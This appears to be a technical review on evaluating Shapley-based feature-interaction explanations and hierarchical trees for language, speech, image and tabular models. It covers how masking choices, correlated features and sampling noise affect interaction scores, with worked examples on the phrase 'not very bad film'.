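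The 2024 version reported the opposite. All significant correlations were negative in both models and stronger in BERT, so the paper concluded that BERT relied more on syntax. *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, an earlier workshop version, drew the same conclusion. The 2025 paper used passages of 20 tokens instead of 50 but doesn't explain the reversal. Both results were statistically significant, but significance tests account for chance in the sample of token pairs, not for choices such as where to cut the text.

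The evidence on idioms is better. Words in both "strong" expressions, such as "close call", and "weak" ones, such as "near miss", tend to occur together, but only strong expressions change the meaning of their words. In the 2025 version, tokens in both kinds of expression interacted more than other pairs the same distance apart, and tokens in strong expressions interacted most. Comparing the two kinds is the study's most useful control, because it separates a change of meaning from co-occurrence.

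An appendix to the 2024 version reports that in XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, parts of the same English, German or Turkish word interacted less than adjacent tokens did in general. Singhvi and colleagues suggest this is because the model can easily predict a missing part from the rest of the word. A tree built from such scores could therefore split a word before it split an idiom, so weak interaction doesn't show that a model treats two tokens as separate units.

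For speech, they used Wav2Vec 2.0 and about 20 minutes of recordings, and replaced absent slices of sound with silence. The sound of a vowel depends on the consonants around it, so a model has to interpret them together. As phonetics would predict, interactions between consecutive slices were stronger where a consonant met a vowel than where two consonants met. They also tended to be stronger for vowel-like consonants, such as the first sound in "universe", than for stops such as "p", although "g" was a clear exception. Using only consecutive slices controlled for distance but not for loudness. Vowels are louder than most consonants, so replacing them with silence changes the recording more, which might explain part of the difference.

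The image experiments used vision transformers on 100 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs). Pixels near the edge of an object interacted less with their neighbours than pixels further from it did. The edge pixels interacted most with nearby pixels inside the object, but this pattern disappeared at longer distances. Singhvi and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the model ignores a changed pixel near an edge because it looks like a compression artefact.

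### One context instead of an average

Both versions name STII as their measure, but the formula they print is

$$\frac{\lVert\phi(\emptyset)-\phi(A)-\phi(B)+\phi(A,B)\rVert}{\lVert\phi(\emptyset)\rVert}.$$

They define $\phi(A)$ as the Shapley value of $A$. Taken literally, this makes $\phi(\emptyset)$ zero, so the formula divides by zero. The formula makes sense only if $\phi(A)$ is the model's output when $A$ is masked. The numerator is then the size of one discrete derivative, with all the other features present, as in the leave-one-out version of HE.

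The phrase "not very bad film" scores 4. It scores −7 without "not", 1 without "bad" and 1 without either. The difference for "not" and "bad" is therefore $4-(-7)-1+1=11$, while order-2 STII gives 9. For "very" and "bad", the difference is $4-3-1+1=1$, while STII gives −1. The double bars in the formula would then remove the sign, so a reader couldn't tell whether two words strengthen or counteract each other.

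Singhvi and colleagues also report that they estimated Shapley values by sampling random orders, so their code may average over contexts even though the formula doesn't. If the code follows the formula, the results describe interactions in nearly complete text, which is reasonable to study because it resembles what the models saw in training. But in a 20-token passage, STII gives this context a weight of only 1/190, so we would learn little about STII from the results.

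### Why a match with grammar is not proof

Suppose a faulty sentiment classifier ignores "not" and gives "not very bad film" a score of −7. A faithful tree would join "not" last, with an interaction of 0, and an analyst would see the mistake. A tree that joined "not" to "very bad" would look more sensible to a linguist but would hide the fault. Choosing between explanation methods by comparing their trees with a parser's would therefore favor the wrong method here.

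Agreement with human structure is therefore evidence only when there is independent reason to think the model uses that structure. It is most persuasive when it confirms a precise prediction that could easily have failed, such as the difference between "close call" and "near miss", and least persuasive when researchers find an explanation after seeing the result, as with the compression artefacts.

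Agreement between explanation methods has a similar weakness. As Oh points out, two methods that agree on a prediction may both be unfaithful to the model. For example, they may mask features in the same way and so make the same error.

### How masking creates and hides interactions

When Singhvi and colleagues replaced either of two pixels in a photograph of a skunk with the reference value, the classifier changed its answer to "mouse". When they replaced both, the answer was "skunk" again. If "skunk" counts as 1 and any other answer as 0, the interaction is $1-0-0+1=2$, the largest possible for an output between 0 and 1. They suggest that a single black pixel in the fur looked like an eye. If so, the interaction came from masking, which added what looked like an eye to the photograph.

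The overall results were similar whether the reference value was black or the average colour. So averages over many images can be stable even when the explanation of a single image depends on the reference.

Correlated features cause a more systematic problem. Suppose a model adds two features that are always equal and have a mean of 0, and both are 1 in the input being explained. The model's output is 2. If the mean replaces an absent feature, the output is 1 with either feature present and 0 with neither. The interaction is $2-1-1+0=0$, as one would expect from a sum. Under conditional masking, knowing one feature reveals the other, so the output is 2 with either feature present. The interaction is then $2-2-2+0=-2$, although the model hasn't changed.

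The table gives the interaction for this model and two others, assuming that the shared value is 1 or −1 with equal probability.

| Model | Mean as reference | Marginal masking | Conditional masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_2$ | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Conditional masking gives an interaction for the sum and none for the product. The product is always 1 in the data, so knowing either feature doesn't help an observer predict the output. In the last row, $x_2$ appears to interact with $x_1$ even though the model never uses $x_2$. A clustering method using these scores could merge the two features and present them as a unit of the model's reasoning.

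### Functional ANOVA

These differences follow from functional ANOVA, a statistical method that writes a model as a sum of functions of single features, pairs and larger sets:

$$F(x)=f_\emptyset+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\cdots$$

The function for a set $S$ is the model's output with the features in $S$ fixed, averaged over the other features, minus the functions for all proper subsets of $S$. The same recursion defines the Möbius coefficients. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) use this in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* to show that the function for $S$, evaluated at the input being explained, equals the Möbius coefficient of $S$. Each way of masking uses a different average, so it decomposes the same model differently.

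For the linear model $\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$ with normally distributed features, the interaction is 0 under marginal masking. Under conditional masking they derive

$$f_{12}=-\frac{\beta_2\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2}(x_1-\mu_1)-\frac{\beta_1\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_2^2}(x_2-\mu_2),$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the means and variances and $\sigma_{12}$ is the covariance. When the two features are identical, $\sigma_{12}$ equals each variance, and the formula gives the −2 from the example. The score of each single feature already includes what it reveals about the other, so the interaction has to subtract the amount counted twice.

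The choice of masking method matters less if the features are independent, because marginal and conditional masking then give the same results. If the model is also linear in each feature separately, as $x_1x_2$ is, replacing masked features with their means gives those results too.

Fumagalli and colleagues tested the effect of correlation on a model with four features, one of which was noise absent from the target formula. They raised the correlation between each pair of features from 0 to 0.5 and then 0.9. At 0.9, conditional masking gave the noise feature about as large an individual effect as the three features in the formula. With fixed reference values, the correlation did not affect the scores.

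Aas and colleagues disagree, warning that assuming independence can produce very wrong explanations even for a linear model. However, they define the correct answer as the one from conditional masking, so whether the warning applies depends on what the analyst wants to know. Conditional masking is suitable for finding out what to expect from the model when only part of a customer's record is known, but not for finding out which features the model combines.

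Marginal masking and fixed reference values are better for that second question, but they create inputs that never occur in the data, such as $x_1=1$ with $x_2=-1$. A network's output for such an input may be arbitrary. Oh uses marginal masking by default, then repeats the analysis with replacement values from similar rows of the training data. If a pair interacts only in the repeated analysis, its score probably comes from correlation between the features.

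### Models with known interactions

Stronger tests don't depend on what people expect a model to do. They also need to check the interactions or clusters themselves, whereas deleting or scattering important words mainly tests how a method ranks words and phrases.

One option is to test the methods on a model whose interactions are known. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained networks to classify strings from artificial languages until the networks made no mistakes. Since the grammar was known, they could check whether each method recovered its rules. Some methods did, but only in specific configurations. Even perfect accuracy doesn't fully determine the correct interaction scores, because the scores depend on how a network responds to strings containing padding tokens, and two networks that classify every string correctly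 can respond to these differently.

A trained model may also fail to learn an interaction, or learn one that isn't there. Oh therefore ran the test on the original functions as well as on models fitted to data from them. Oh's method found every interaction in the functions and no false ones. When it was applied to the fitted models, 86–91% of the pairs it ranked highest were real, compared with 91–95% for methods designed to detect interactions. Some of these errors may come from the models rather than the explanations. If a model has learned a false interaction, a faithful method should report it, even though the test counts this as a mistake.

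For groups of features, the score also depends on how the test treats partial matches. Xu and colleagues give the example of a true group of age, sex, weight and height. A method that finds only age, sex and weight has found three of the six pairs, but it gets no credit if the whole group has to match. They therefore reported scores for both whole groups and pairs, and iSHAP still scored higher than $n$-Shapley values on each.

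### Predicting masked outputs

An analyst can test an explanation of a real model without knowing the true interactions, by computing the explanation from some masked inputs and using it to predict the model's output on others. Tsai and colleagues designed Faith-Shap to make such predictions, and Kang and colleagues used them to evaluate SPEX.

The same idea can test a tree. Cutting it at some level gives a set of clusters, and if these don't interact, the output for several clusters together should be the sum of their separate outputs. The phrase "not very bad" scores 3, and the three possible ways to merge two of its words first predict quite different scores:

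| First merge | Predicted score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| "not … bad" | $2+0=2$ | 1 |
| "not very" | $0-6=-6$ | 9 |
| "very bad" | $-8+0=-8$ | 11 |

The two trees that keep neighbouring words together do far worse on the test than the one that joins "not" and "bad". The difference measures how much the contiguity constraint worsens a tree. The test also applies to every level of a tree, so it can show where a bad merge occurred.

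The test of iSHAP on mixed rows of data was similar, and Xu and colleagues also broke down its results by kind of model. Every method was almost perfectly accurate on linear models, which only confirms that the methods work when there are no interactions to find. Among the other models, iSHAP had an $R^2$ above 0.9 on support vector machines and random forests, while LIME did poorly on neural networks and $n$-Shapley values did badly on nearest-neighbour models.

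Accurate predictions still can't show that the masking was appropriate. In the earlier example, the model reads only $x_1$, and $x_2$ is an exact copy of it. Under conditional masking, the scores are 1 for each feature and −1 for the pair. They correctly predict the output for every subset, which is 0 with neither feature and 1 with either or both. With the mean as the reference, the scores are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for both $x_2$ and the pair, and they are also correct for every subset. Only the scores that use the mean show that the model ignores $x_2$.

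### Does the tree stay the same?

An explanation should also survive small changes in how the analyst computes it. Trees are fragile because each merge depends on which of two scores is larger. When the scores are close, a little sampling noise can reverse their order, and a greedy algorithm never undoes the wrong merge.

Suppose an analyst estimates the SII scores in "not very bad film" from random contexts and lets only neighbouring words merge. The exact scores are 1.5 for "not very" and −0.5 for "very bad", so "not very" should merge first. With four random contexts for each pair, "very bad" merges first in 18% of trees. With 16 contexts, this falls to 2.5%. If any words may merge, "not" and "bad" always merge first, because their estimated score is at least 8 and no other pair's can exceed 3.

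To label how a feature acts, Oh resamples the replacement values 300 times, repeats the labelling each time and reports how often the most common label appears. An analyst could likewise rebuild a tree from each resample and print each cluster's frequency beside it. In the example with four contexts, the cluster "not very" would appear in about 82% of the trees, so readers would know not to rely on it.

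Raising the order of the index adds noise. On 32 tabular datasets, the sampling-based correction in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* reliably improved scores for single features but sometimes worsened scores for sets of three or more features. If a tree changes between order 2 and order 3, the analyst therefore needs to repeat the sampling at each order to check whether the change is real.

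Some instability has nothing to do with noise. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish a pure effect, measured with no other features present, from a full effect, measured with all of them present. A partial effect is an average over contexts, as in SII. For the running example, the exact values are:

| Pair | Pure | Partial (SII) | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 8 | 9.5 | 11 |
| very, bad | −2 | −0.5 | 1 |
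| not, very | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |

"Not" and "bad" have the strongest interaction in every column, so that result doesn't depend on the context, but the position of "very" does. When only neighbours can merge, "very" joins "bad" first under the pure effects and "not" first under the other two. Changing the order of an index can also change the tree, as it did for STII.

Comparing pure and full effects takes little compute, because each effect needs only four model runs per pair. The comparison can also reveal interactions from single-feature scores. Fumagalli and colleagues analysed the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" with a sentiment model. The word "but" lowered the score by itself and raised it in the full sentence. The pair scores showed strong positive interactions between "but" and both "bad" and "enjoyable".

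Checking stability can expose an unreliable tree, but it can't establish that a tree is faithful to the model. For example, a rule that always branches to the right produces the same tree for every sample, mask and order without running the model.
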